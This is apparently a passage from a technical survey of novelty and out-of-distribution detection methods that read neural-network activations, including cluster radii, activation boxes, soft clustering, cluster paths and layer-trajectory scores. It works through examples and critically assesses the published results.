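When the match is a distance, the equivalent of vigilance is a radius around each centroid. Das and Jena (2026), in *DSCA*, use one to organise the internal vectors of a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. For each cluster $j$, they track the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the members' distances from the centroid. An input does not fit the cluster if it lies further away than

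$$d_j = \mu_j + \alpha\,\sigma_j$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the rule more lenient.

Suppose cluster A has a mean distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and cluster B has a mean distance of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the limits are 3 for A and 10 for B. A new vector is at distance 4 from A's centroid and 5 from B's. It is novel by A's rule, at four standard deviations above A's mean distance, but ordinary by B's rule, at half a standard deviation below B's mean distance.

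Whether the vector counts as novel depends on the order of the steps. Das and Jena find the nearest centroid first and check only that cluster's limit, so their procedure would treat the vector as novel. A detector that checked every limit would accept it as a member of B, which seems the better answer here, since most of B's members are probably further from B's centroid than this vector is. However, checking every limit could let a broad cluster like B accept many novel inputs. In two dimensions B's circle has 11 times the area of A's, and the ratio of volumes grows rapidly with more dimensions.

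A single radius for all clusters would work badly in this example. A radius of 3 would exclude most of B's own members, and a radius of 10 would admit vectors 16 standard deviations beyond A's mean distance. Real clusters also differ in size. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) measured the radius that enclosed 95% of the training images in each cluster of an image classifier, and the largest was almost 2.5 times the smallest. To adjust for this, they replace an input's raw distance with its rank among the distances of the cluster's own members. The example vector would be further out than nearly all of A's members but only about 31% of B's, if B's distances follow a normal distribution. In their tests, neither cluster-specific nor shared thresholds consistently performed better.

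### How many deviations to allow

If the distances in a cluster follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of members lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so $\alpha = 2$ gives a false alarm rate of about 2.3%. Without that assumption, the rate can be almost nine times as high. For a distance $D$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$P(D \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

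which is 1/5, or 20%, for $k = 2$.

For any positive number $t$, the quantity $(D-\mu+t)^2$ is at least $(k\sigma+t)^2$ whenever $D$ is at least $\mu + k\sigma$. The average of $(D-\mu+t)^2$ over all members is $\sigma^2+t^2$, so the share of members with $D \ge \mu + k\sigma$ is at most $(\sigma^2+t^2)/(k\sigma+t)^2$. Setting $t = \sigma/k$ minimizes this ratio and proves the bound.

Cluster A can reach the bound. If 80% of its members lie at distance 1.75 and 20% at distance 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, as before. A rule that flags distances of 3 or more would flag a fifth of the cluster. Something similar could happen if k-means merged a common type of request with a rarer one. The false alarms would then always fall on the same kind of customer, and an average over all requests might hide this pattern.

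To guarantee that at most 5% of a cluster's inputs fall outside its radius, whatever their distribution, the operator must allow about 4.4 standard deviations. That would raise A's radius to 4.2, and the example vector would fall inside it. The operator can avoid this trade-off by setting each radius at the distance within which 95% of the cluster's calibration inputs fall. This percentile works for any distribution, but it requires enough data in every cluster. With 2,000 calibration requests spread over 100 clusters, each cluster has about 20, so its 95th percentile depends on the one or two most distant requests.

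### Whether the vectors form clusters at all

A radius is less useful if the clusters overlap, and how much they overlap depends on how the model was trained. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: ordinary classification, supervised contrastive learning, and SimCLR. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the vectors of images in the same class and pushes other images away. SimCLR uses no labels and pulls together only altered copies of the same image.

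They measured separation by comparing $a$, a typical distance between members of a cluster, with $b$, a typical distance from those members to the closest other cluster:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the separation is 0.6. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 4, it is −0.2, because members are typically closer to the other cluster than to one another.

Before training, the ten classes had negative separation. Both methods that use labels increased it steadily, and supervised contrastive learning increased it faster and further. SimCLR improved separation somewhat early in training and then almost not at all. Cats and dogs separated poorly under every method. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran k-means with ten clusters on the supervised contrastive vectors, about 90% of the images in a typical cluster shared a class, so the clusters largely matched the labels.

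Better separation did not reliably improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and one cluster per class, supervised contrastive learning and ordinary classification had similar AUROCs, only slightly above SimCLR's. SimCLR did better when all the known images were treated as a single cluster, so that the score measured distance from the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, ordinary classification with cosine similarity beat every contrastive method.

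The retailer's case may be closer to SimCLR's, because nobody trained the language model to separate questions about returns from questions about refunds. The model's clusters might reflect a message's length or tone more than its subject. The retailer could check this by reading a sample of messages from each cluster before setting any limits.

### Boxes around each cluster's activations

A radius allows the same deviation in every direction, although some neurons vary far more than others. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead set a separate range for each neuron. For each class, they collect the activations of correctly classified training images at a layer near the output and cluster them with k-means. They then record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box, and a new image passes only if its activations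 lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

One box in their small worked example runs from 0 to 0.04 on one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on another. Activations of (0.03, 0.35) would fall inside the box, but (0.03, 0.45) would fall outside it because the second value is too high. Tying the boxes to the predicted class also helps, because a novel image whose activations fall inside one class's box still triggers an alarm if the network predicts another class whose boxes do not contain them.

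The monitor never rejects an image used to build the boxes, but its false alarm rate on new images tends to rise with the number of neurons. If a cluster has 1,000 training images, a new image of the same kind has a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high on any given neuron, and the same chance of setting a new low. If the neurons varied independently, the chance of falling outside the box on at least one neuron would be about 8% with 40 neurons, the size of the last hidden layer in one of the tested networks, and 87% with 1,024. Actual rates would be lower because real neurons are correlated and many have a lowest value of exactly zero, but a large modern model would still need boxes somewhat wider than the range of the training images.

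Henzinger and colleagues provided that slack by enlarging the boxes. On handwritten digits, with five known classes and five novel ones, enlarging every box by about 9% removed all false alarms. On German traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% from the start.

They also prove that if the boxes contain the activations of every possible input from the known classes, every alarm means the predicted class is wrong. No finite sample can confirm that condition. To simulate it, they extended the boxes to cover the known-class test images, which necessarily removed the false alarms and often reduced detection only slightly. Larger reference sets might therefore reduce false alarms with little loss of detection, at least for small networks and simple images like these. Their detection figures count every wrong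 prediction as a case to detect, including misclassified images from known classes, so they don't measure novelty detection alone.

Other shapes worked less well. Balls were too coarse because neurons have different ranges. Octagons, which also limit pairs of neurons jointly, took 121 seconds on the digits, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. Boxes in four layers detected more novel inputs than octagons and raised fewer false alarms, but the comparison is uneven because the octagons covered only one layer.

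### Matching several clusters at once

An ordinary input can lie between clusters, as a request about both a late parcel and a refund might. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, allow for this with a method called NNK-Means. It tries to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of several nearby centroids, with no negative weights, and uses the remaining error as the novelty score. For plain vectors, with $c_i$ for the nearby centroids and $\theta_i$ for their weights, the error is

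$$\min_{\theta \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert z - \sum_i \theta_i c_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The published score also allows other measures of similarity, and it omits a term that is the same for all vectors of equal length.

Suppose there are centroids at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6) are both 0.72 from their nearest centroid, so k-means gives them the same score. They get different scores if we instead rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of the centroids, allow no negative weights, and measure the error. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 rebuild the first vector exactly. The second needs a negative weight on (1, 0), so the closest allowed sum is (0, 0.6), which leaves an error of length 0.6. This method thus treats mixtures of known patterns as ordinary. It would also rebuild (6, 6) exactly, although that vector is far from both centroids, so the vectors need similar lengths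 for the score to work.

Gulati and colleagues tested the method on vectors from Sentence-BERT, a small text encoder. On the 20 Newsgroups collection, they treated some discussion topics as known and the rest as novel. The table gives the AUROC before and after they fine-tuned the encoder on the known topics.

| Topics known | k-means, before | NNK-Means, before | k-means, after | NNK-Means, after |
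|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Soft assignment helped when the encoder had only general training, but after fine-tuning the two methods performed almost equally. They also scored within half a point of each other on Banking77, a set of bank requests, and CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. Fine-tuning probably groups each topic's inputs more tightly, so fewer ordinary inputs fall between centroids.

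Clustering itself accounts for most of the reduction in storage and time. On CLINC150, NNK-Means stored 2,000 centroids instead of 15,000 training vectors and scored the test set in 0.6 seconds. Nearest neighbours took 7.0 seconds and k-means took 0.7. With 2,000 centroids for 150 intents, the clusters are much smaller than intents, so both clustering methods work more like a compressed nearest-neighbour search than a match to recognisable groups. Gulati and colleagues chose the number of centroids using validation data that included novel inputs, which an operator would not normally have.

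Their examples show how the score can disagree with the labels. In one case, the known topics included items for sale. An advertisement for used beekeeping equipment from that topic had an error of 0.44, while an advertisement for medical amplifier boards from a novel topic, medicine, had a lower error of 0.20. The second advertisement closely resembles known sales posts and counts as novel only because its writer posted it to the medical newsgroup.

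### Rare paths through the layers

An input may fit a familiar cluster at every layer and still combine those clusters in an unfamiliar way. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) cluster the vectors at each of several layers and describe an input by the sequence of clusters it falls into, such as 2→5→1. They designed these paths mainly to show what a network has learned, but also use rare paths as a sign of novelty.

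Their detector first summarises each layer's vector, then clusters the summaries:

1. Reduce the vector at each layer to six numbers: its maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length.
2. At each layer, fit a mixture of $K$ Gaussians to the summaries of the training images, and assign each image to its most likely component.
3. For each component, set a floor at a chosen percentile of its members' log-likelihoods.
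4. For a new image, find the component at each layer, but write −1 in the path if the likelihood is below the floor.
5. Flag the image if the share of training images with the same path is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this on three small image classifiers, one trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), one on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and one on CIFAR-10. For each classifier, the novel images came from seven datasets: the two used to train the other classifiers, two kinds of random noise, a set of assorted images, LSUN and STL-10. They compared the detector with the softmax baseline, ODIN and a nearest-neighbour method that uses several layers. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with the best competing result on each measure. The last two columns show the share of novel images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known ones.

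| Known images | AUROC, best competitor | AUROC, paths | Novel accepted, best competitor | Novel accepted, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.94 | 0.97 | 25% | 7% |
| SVHN | 0.96 | 0.97 | 21% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 65% | 7% |

These are large improvements, especially on CIFAR-10, but the test was fairly easy. Two of the seven collections were pure noise, and most of the others look nothing like the known images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also chose $K$ using 10,000 images from the same source as the assorted images, so the result on that collection was not independent of the tuning. They did not compare their method with the Mahalanobis distance, the obvious baseline for a method that fits Gaussians.

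Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so by the label rule most of its images are not novel to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Yet the seven AUROCs average 0.97, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.75 on STL-10 even if the other six are perfect. The detector must therefore separate many STL-10 images from CIFAR-10 images of the same kinds of object by their source or appearance, and the benchmark counts this as success.

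It is also unclear how much the paths contribute. A likelihood below the floor at a single layer can make the whole path rare, so the floors might detect many novel images without the sequence. Testing the floors alone would settle this, but the experiment did not include that test.

Path rarity also becomes a weaker signal as the number of possible paths grows. Four layers with 100 clusters each allow $100^4$ (100 million) paths. Even a million reference inputs would leave at least 99% of them empty, and an ordinary new input could easily take one of the empty paths. Using fewer clusters puts more reference inputs on each path, on average, but it also makes novel inputs more likely to share a path with known ones.

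Paths become sparse quickly, as an experiment with a vision transformer shows. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the output, which allows 800,000 paths. Their 150,000 ImageNet images followed 28,712 of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. The remaining 79,500 or so were spread over 27,712 paths, roughly three per path, so more than half of the known images followed rare paths.

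The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species, can be used to estimate the resulting rate of false alarms. The estimated chance that the next input takes an unseen path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If half of those 27,712 paths had only one image, about 9% of new ImageNet images would take an unseen path, and a detector that flagged every unseen path would flag all of them.

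Small changes to an image can also move it to another path. On the face classifier, with four layers of five clusters, Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted images by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%. Accuracy was still 92% by their measure, but only 78% of the cluster assignments stayed the same. Assignments changed in an average of 0.88 layers per image, so between 22% and 88% of the images ended up on a different path. They treat this sensitivity as an early warning that the network's processing is changing. In a novelty detector, it also causes false alarms, because a slightly shifted image of a face is not a novel input.

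### When a refused input should start a new cluster

An input that fits no existing cluster may be a one-off or the first of many. Das and Jena need to tell these apart because their system corrects a vision-language model over time and attaches a small correction module to each cluster. During training, an input beyond the nearest cluster's limit immediately starts a new cluster. The new cluster's correction module stays inactive until the cluster has 32 members, enough to estimate its main directions of variation. The clusters no longer change once the system is in use.

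In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) wait longer before creating a cluster. Their system groups recordings of simulated robots by behaviour. Recordings that lie outside every cluster's radius become candidates, and the system then looks for groups among them. A new cluster therefore depends less on which unusual input arrives first, but the system has to store the candidates and takes longer to decide.

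A safety detector should not add a new cluster just because similar inputs recur. If 32 customers ask the retailer's assistant about chest pain, their questions may form a tight group. A system that turned this group into a known cluster would stop flagging such questions, even though the retailer had not checked any of the medical answers. It is safer to have the system propose a cluster and a person decide whether it belongs to the service. Until then, the group can be used to label alarms of the same kind.

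Accepting a novel input by mistake can also cause later ones to be accepted. Suppose cluster A, which has a limit of 3, is updated with each new member, and that member gets a weight of 10% in the running mean and variance of the distances. A novel input at distance 2.9 passes and raises the limit to about 3.2. One at 3.1, which the original limit would have excluded, now passes and raises the limit to 3.4, and another at 3.3 raises it to 3.6. The centroid also moves towards these inputs, which reduces its distance to similar ones. Ordinary inputs in between would lower the limit again, so the danger is greatest when novel inputs arrive together or when someone sends them deliberately.

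The opposite mistake is to split a known group. If an ordinary but unusual returns request starts its own cluster, later returns requests may join either that cluster or the original one. Each cluster then has fewer members to estimate its limits from, and in Das and Jena's system a correction learned in one may not reach the other. Das and Jena list wrong assignments between overlapping concepts as a limitation. After 1,000 successive corrections, their system correctly answered 96.9% of the corrected questions in one benchmark, compared with 92.9% for the best competing method. They did not test the rule for creating clusters separately, so this result supports only the system as a whole.

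Retraining the model can invalidate the clusters even if every past decision was right, because the same inputs then produce different vectors. Mone and colleagues therefore regroup the old recordings after each round of fine-tuning and compute new centroids and radii before they judge any new ones. They aim for the same number of clusters as before, which may not match the number people expected. For a simulated robot arm trained in six behaviours, they found twelve clusters, because the arm could carry out each behaviour with its elbow up or down.

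## The view that novelty shows in how a representation changes between layers

Two inputs can end up with nearly the same final vector after very different processing, and a detector that reads only the last layer cannot distinguish them. Suppose a known input's vector moves over three layers from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (3, 0), while a novel input's vector moves from (0, 3) to (3, 3) to (3, 0). Any score computed from the final vector alone is the same for both, but the total distance travelled is 2 for the known input and 6 for the novel one.

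*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) states this argument in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let $E$ be the final vector and $R$ all the earlier ones, with distribution $P$ for known inputs and $Q$ for novel ones. The chain rule gives

$$D(P_{R,E}\,\Vert\,Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E\,\Vert\,Q_E) + \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_E}\, D(P_{R|E=e}\,\Vert\,Q_{R|E=e})$$

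The first term on the right is the difference that shows in the final vector, and the second is the difference that remains among inputs with the same final vector. If every input ended at the same point, the first term would be zero. If known inputs always took route A to that point, and novel ones took it only 10% of the time, the second term would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

This identity shows where extra evidence would have to be, but not that any exists. If every layer is invertible, the final vector determines the whole path and the remaining term is zero. The network computes each vector from the one before, so the path adds no information beyond its first vector. The path can only help if later layers discard or compress something that a detector could still read from earlier ones. This is plausible for a classifier, which can label a dog correctly without keeping the details of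 the background.

### Several measures of change

No single statistic called the representation-change ratio is standard, and papers measure change between layers in several ways. The simplest is the raw change, the length of the difference between adjacent layers' vectors. Dividing it by the length of the earlier vector gives a ratio:

$$\Delta_\ell = \lVert z_{\ell+1} - z_\ell\rVert, \qquad \rho_\ell = \frac{\lVert z_{\ell+1} - z_\ell\rVert}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert}$$

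A change of length 1 gives a ratio of 0.2 for a vector of length 5, but only 0.02 for a vector of length 50. The choice between the raw change and the ratio matters in transformers, where each layer adds its output to the existing vector and the vectors often grow longer with depth. The ratio adjusts for that growth, but it also rises when a vector is short for some other reason. Müller and Hein's plain-coloured images, for example, often produced short vectors, so their ratios could be high even if the layer made an ordinary change.

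Another measure is the change in direction, which is the angle between the two vectors:

$$\theta_\ell = \arccos\frac{z_\ell^\top z_{\ell+1}}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert\,\lVert z_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

A vector that goes from (5, 0) to (6, 0) gets longer without turning, while one that goes from (5, 0) to (5, 1) turns by about 11 degrees. In both cases the raw change is 1 and its ratio to the starting length is 0.2, so of these three measures, only the angle distinguishes the two changes.

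All three measures require adjacent vectors to have the same number of dimensions. Most transformers satisfy this, but many convolutional networks change the size of their vectors from stage to stage. De la Jara and colleagues therefore measure changes within each stage and use a fixed random projection to compare vectors across stages.

The layers need not be adjacent either. *PARALLAX* (2026), which concerns false statements by language models, includes a method called DRIFT that compares every pair among four selected layers. Other detectors measure changes in attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses these changes to detect when a model describes objects that are not in a picture. With the full sequence of changes, its detector reached an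 AUROC of 0.88. Replacing the sequence with its mean, maximum and standard deviation lowered the AUROC by 7 points, and keeping only the maximum lowered it by 15. That task is not novelty detection, but the result suggests that reducing the sequence to a single number per input can discard much of its information.

### Layer scores as a curve

Functional data analysis is a branch of statistics that treats a whole curve as one observation. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023), the curve consists of one score per layer of an image classifier. The method has four steps:

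1. At each layer, average the training vectors of each class $y$ to get a class mean $\mu_{\ell,y}$.
2. For a new image, measure how far its vector extends in the direction of each class mean, and average these lengths using the classifier's own probabilities $p_y$ as weights.
3. Divide each layer's result by the largest value in the training set, which gives a curve $u(x)$ on a common scale.
4. Multiply the curve by the average training curve $\bar u$, layer by layer, and add up the products. A low total suggests novelty.

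In symbols, the layer score before rescaling and the final score are

$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_y p_y(x)\,\frac{z_\ell^\top\mu_{\ell,y}}{\lVert\mu_{\ell,y}\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_\ell u_\ell(x)\,\bar u_\ell$$

Dadalto and colleagues argue that scores at successive layers are strongly correlated for known images, and that novel images produce curves with a different shape or height. However, their final score captures shape only partly. As they acknowledge, it is a weighted sum over layers, so reordering the layers would not change it. The weights come from the average training curve. If that curve is (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), a new image with exactly the same curve scores 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.96. An image with the curve (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), which falls where the training curve rises, also scores 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.96.

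With ImageNet as the known data and a ResNet-50 classifier, the method detected 74.5% of novel images while accepting 95% of known ones. The best competing method, ReAct, detected 67.8%. On a vision transformer, the method detected only 44.7%, while the best competing method detected 58.8%. Using the Mahalanobis distance as the layer score raised the method's detection rate to 56.1%.

To check how much the extra layers contributed, Dadalto and colleagues applied the same layer score to only the penultimate layer of a DenseNet-121 classifier. They also tried using a Mahalanobis distance instead of a weighted sum to combine the layer scores. The table gives the share of novel images detected when the detector accepts 95% of known ones.

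| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 78.9% | 61.9% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| All layers, weighted sum | 65.7% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 88.3% | 68.6% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 40.1% | 26.6% | 20.8% | 73.5% | 40.3% |

The average gain over the penultimate layer is only 3.3 points. The extra layers helped a great deal on Textures but hurt on iNaturalist. Textures differ from ordinary photographs in their fine patterns, which early layers tend to represent, whereas an unfamiliar plant may be distinguishable from familiar images only in the later layers. The averages are also approximate because Places and Textures contain images of known classes.

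### How sharply a layer responds

BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection) measures how much a layer's output would change if its input vector shifted slightly. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues expect this sensitivity to be low for known inputs and higher for novel ones (*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, 2023).

They measure it with the Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$, which lists how fast each number in the next layer's vector changes with each number in the current one. The score is the sum of its squared entries:

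$$\phi_\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial (z_{\ell+1})_i}{\partial (z_\ell)_j}\right)^2$$

A layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(2a, b)$ has a Jacobian with entries 2, 0, 0 and 1, so its score is 4 + 1 = 5. A layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(10a, b)$ has a score of 101.

For vectors of 768 numbers, the Jacobian has 589,824 entries, which would be expensive to compute for every input and layer. BLOOD estimates the sum instead:

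1. Draw two random vectors, $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Compute $J_\ell v$, the rate at which the next vector changes when the current one moves in direction $v$. Standard software can do this without constructing the whole matrix.
3. Multiply by $w$ and square the result, which gives $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$.
4. Repeat with 50 pairs of random vectors and average.

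The average is correct in expectation. The square expands into products of pairs of Jacobian entries, and each product of two different entries is multiplied by a random factor with a mean of zero, so these products average out and only the squared entries remain.

Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on two text encoders, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, after fine-tuning each on eight classification tasks. The novel texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection. The table averages the published AUROCs over the eight tasks.

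| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BLOOD, averaged over layers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BLOOD, last layer | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.90 |

BLOOD has the advantage of needing no training data, which often isn't available for a model that someone else trained. The Mahalanobis distance, which does need training data, beat the last-layer version of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Averaging BLOOD over all layers was no better than the softmax baseline, so most of the useful signal came from a single transition near the output. The choice of layer affects other detectors too.

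The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning smooths the network's transformations around the known data and leaves them sharper elsewhere. To check this, Jelenić and colleagues measured how far each text's vectors moved during fine-tuning. With ELECTRA, known texts usually moved further than novel ones, as expected. With RoBERTa on the four harder tasks, known texts moved about as far as novel ones or less, yet BLOOD still beat the softmax baseline on three of those tasks. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that fitting a hard task changed the model more, which made its transformations sharper for novel texts.

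A further experiment supports this account and reveals a weakness in BLOOD. Jelenić and colleagues cut a patent classification task down to two classes and fine-tuned ELECTRA again. BLOOD's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.72, while the softmax baseline's rose from 0.79 to 0.93. The novel texts still came from the same source, so BLOOD's success depends on how hard the training task was as well as how unusual the new text is.

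BLOOD was also weak on near novelty. With RoBERTa, its AUROC was 0.62 when half the topics in a newsgroup collection were novel, compared with 0.69 for the softmax baseline. When the known texts were film reviews and the novel ones were Yelp reviews, both labelled by sentiment, BLOOD scored 0.63 and the baseline 0.54. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD is more sensitive to how a text is written than to whether its class is new.

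### Changes in distance during mathematical reasoning

The trajectory volatility score, or TV score, combines the distance view with the path view. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, designed it for language models that answer maths problems:

1. At each layer, average the vectors of the tokens in the model's answer to get $y_\ell$.
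2. Fit a Gaussian to the corresponding averages for known problems, separately at each layer.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $f_\ell$ of the new answer at each layer.
4. Average the absolute change in this distance from one layer to the next.

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lvert f_\ell - f_{\ell-1}\rvert$$

If the squared distances from the known data at four successive layers are 10, 30, 12 and 25, the changes are 20, 18 and 13, and the TV score is their average, 17. An answer with a squared distance of 40 at every layer scores zero, although it is further from the known data throughout. The TV score can therefore miss an input that is consistently far away, because it measures only how much the distance changes between layers.

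Wang and colleagues give two reasons to look at the path a representation takes through the layers in mathematics, one of which they call pattern collapse. Very different problems can have the same short answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Answers also draw on few tokens, mostly digits and symbols. Across seven kinds of maths problem, about 5,400 answer tokens included an average of only 58 different ones, compared with about 2,000 in similar amounts of translated text. As a result, the final vectors lie close together, and distances computed from them carry little information about the problem.

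They also offer a theorem that pattern collapse makes differences between paths more likely, but it provides little support. It assumes that the vectors at different layers are independent, although each layer computes its vector from the previous one. It also concerns the probability that two paths differ at all in their average change, which for continuous vectors is one with or without pattern collapse.

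The other reason is an observation they call early stabilization. In a 32-layer Llama 2 model fine-tuned on simple arithmetic problems, the raw change between layers stayed small until about layer 20. It then rose for both known and novel problems, but fell again within a few layers for known ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has largely finished a familiar problem by then and only makes small adjustments, while the vectors for a novel problem keep changing. They observed this pattern in the raw change $\Delta_\ell$, which is not what the TV score measures.

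The known problems came from MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. Wang and colleagues used 360 of them for fine-tuning and 240 for testing. The near-novel problems came from five other sets of word problems, and the far-novel ones came from five fields of harder mathematics, such as geometry and number theory. Wang and colleagues tested both Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. The table gives AUROCs.

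| Model and novel problems | Best competing method | TV score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, far | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2, near | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 XL, far | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 XL, near | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These gains are large and extend to near novelty, where most detectors do worst, but they are not uniform. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the Llama 2 detector had to flag 83% of known problems as novel to catch 95% of the novel ones. The results were also sensitive to small changes in the score. A smoothed version, meant to reduce the influence of outlier layers, raised GPT-2 XL's far AUROC to 0.97 but lowered Llama 2's near AUROC from 0.93 to 0.57, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing settings.

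The small reference set adds to this sensitivity. Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred answers has no inverse. Any implementation must therefore adjust the matrix or use fewer directions, and that choice affects every distance in the score.

The results may not carry over to other tasks. The retailer's assistant writes varied replies about parcels and refunds, so its final vectors need not cluster as those for numerical answers do. Even in mathematics, language models now often write out their working, which makes the output longer and more varied. Wang and colleagues added worked solutions only when testing an ordinary distance detector, whose results remained erratic.

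Pattern collapse doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Wang and colleagues tested the TV score on multiple-choice questions from eight school subjects, where the answer is always A, B, C or D. They treated each subject in turn as the known one. The TV score did much better than the output probabilities, but only about as well as the Mahalanobis distance of the question's vector at the first layer.

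### When too little change is the warning

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses change between layers to detect wrong answers from language models. It treats a small change as the warning sign, the reverse of early stabilization, because Ding and colleagues expect the representation of a sound answer to develop across layers and that of a wrong answer to stagnate.

The score has two parts. Dispersion is the average distance of the answer's token vectors from their mean, computed at each layer and averaged over layers. Drift follows only the most important tokens. At each layer, the method selects those that receive the most attention from the answer's final token and averages their vectors to get $\bar h_\ell$. The drift is then the average raw change:

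$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\lVert \bar h_{\ell+1} - \bar h_\ell\rVert$$

D2HScore rescales both parts and averages them with equal weight. The selected tokens can differ from layer to layer, so some of the drift may come from switching tokens, even if no single token's vector changes much.

On school maths problems with Llama 3.1, drift alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, and dispersion alone with 0.74. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.98 on a reading test with one reasoning model, but only 0.60 on a general knowledge test with Llama 2.

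The two findings can both be true, because a model can answer a familiar problem wrongly or a novel one correctly. They were also measured on different tokens and averaged differently. But for someone monitoring a maths assistant, a large change between layers could suggest either an unfamiliar problem or a correct answer, and they would need labelled examples to find out which applies.

### Comparing each layer with a typical one

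Instead of measuring the size of a change, a detector can learn what each stage of processing usually looks like for a class. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, do this with a grid that has a row for each layer and a column for each class. Each entry estimates how strongly that layer's activity points to that class. They build and use the grid in five steps:

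1. At each chosen layer, keep only the part of the incoming vector that lies along the main directions of the layer's weight matrix, which most affect its output.
2. Cluster these shorter vectors with a mixture of Gaussians, and record how strongly a new input belongs to each cluster.
3. Use the training labels to learn how often each cluster goes with each class, and turn the memberships into class probabilities for that layer.
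4. Stack the probabilities from all the layers to form the grid.
5. Compare the grid with the typical one for the class that the network finally predicts.

Suppose that when the network labels an image "dog", the probability of "dog" at three successive layers is typically 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A new image with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 looks ordinary at the last layer, but the low value at the middle layer shows that the network reached the same answer in an unusual way.

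The approach resembles Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cluster paths, but it keeps partial memberships, so a slight shift in an image would change the grid's entries only a little. However, the method discards directions that a layer's weights largely ignore, so it could miss novelty that appears only in those directions.

Capelli and colleagues tested the grids on VGG16, a convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They report better results than existing methods, using a fraction of the computation. They use the same score to find misclassified images and deliberate attacks, so a low score alone does not show that an image is novel.

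De la Jara and colleagues go further and predict each layer's vector from the one before. They average the training vectors of each class at each layer to get a typical route. For a new image, they choose a class from its final vector and subtract that class's route at every layer, which leaves a remainder $r_\ell$. A small network, trained only on known images, then predicts each remainder from the previous one. The score adds up the squared prediction errors, each divided by the usual squared error $\sigma^2_{\ell,i}$ for known images:

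$$D(x) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \frac{(r_{\ell+1,i} - \hat r_{\ell+1,i})^2}{\sigma^2_{\ell,i}}$$

An error of 0.3 contributes 9 to the sum if the usual error is 0.1, but only 0.09 if the usual error is 1. A small error therefore adds a lot to the sum where known images are predictable.

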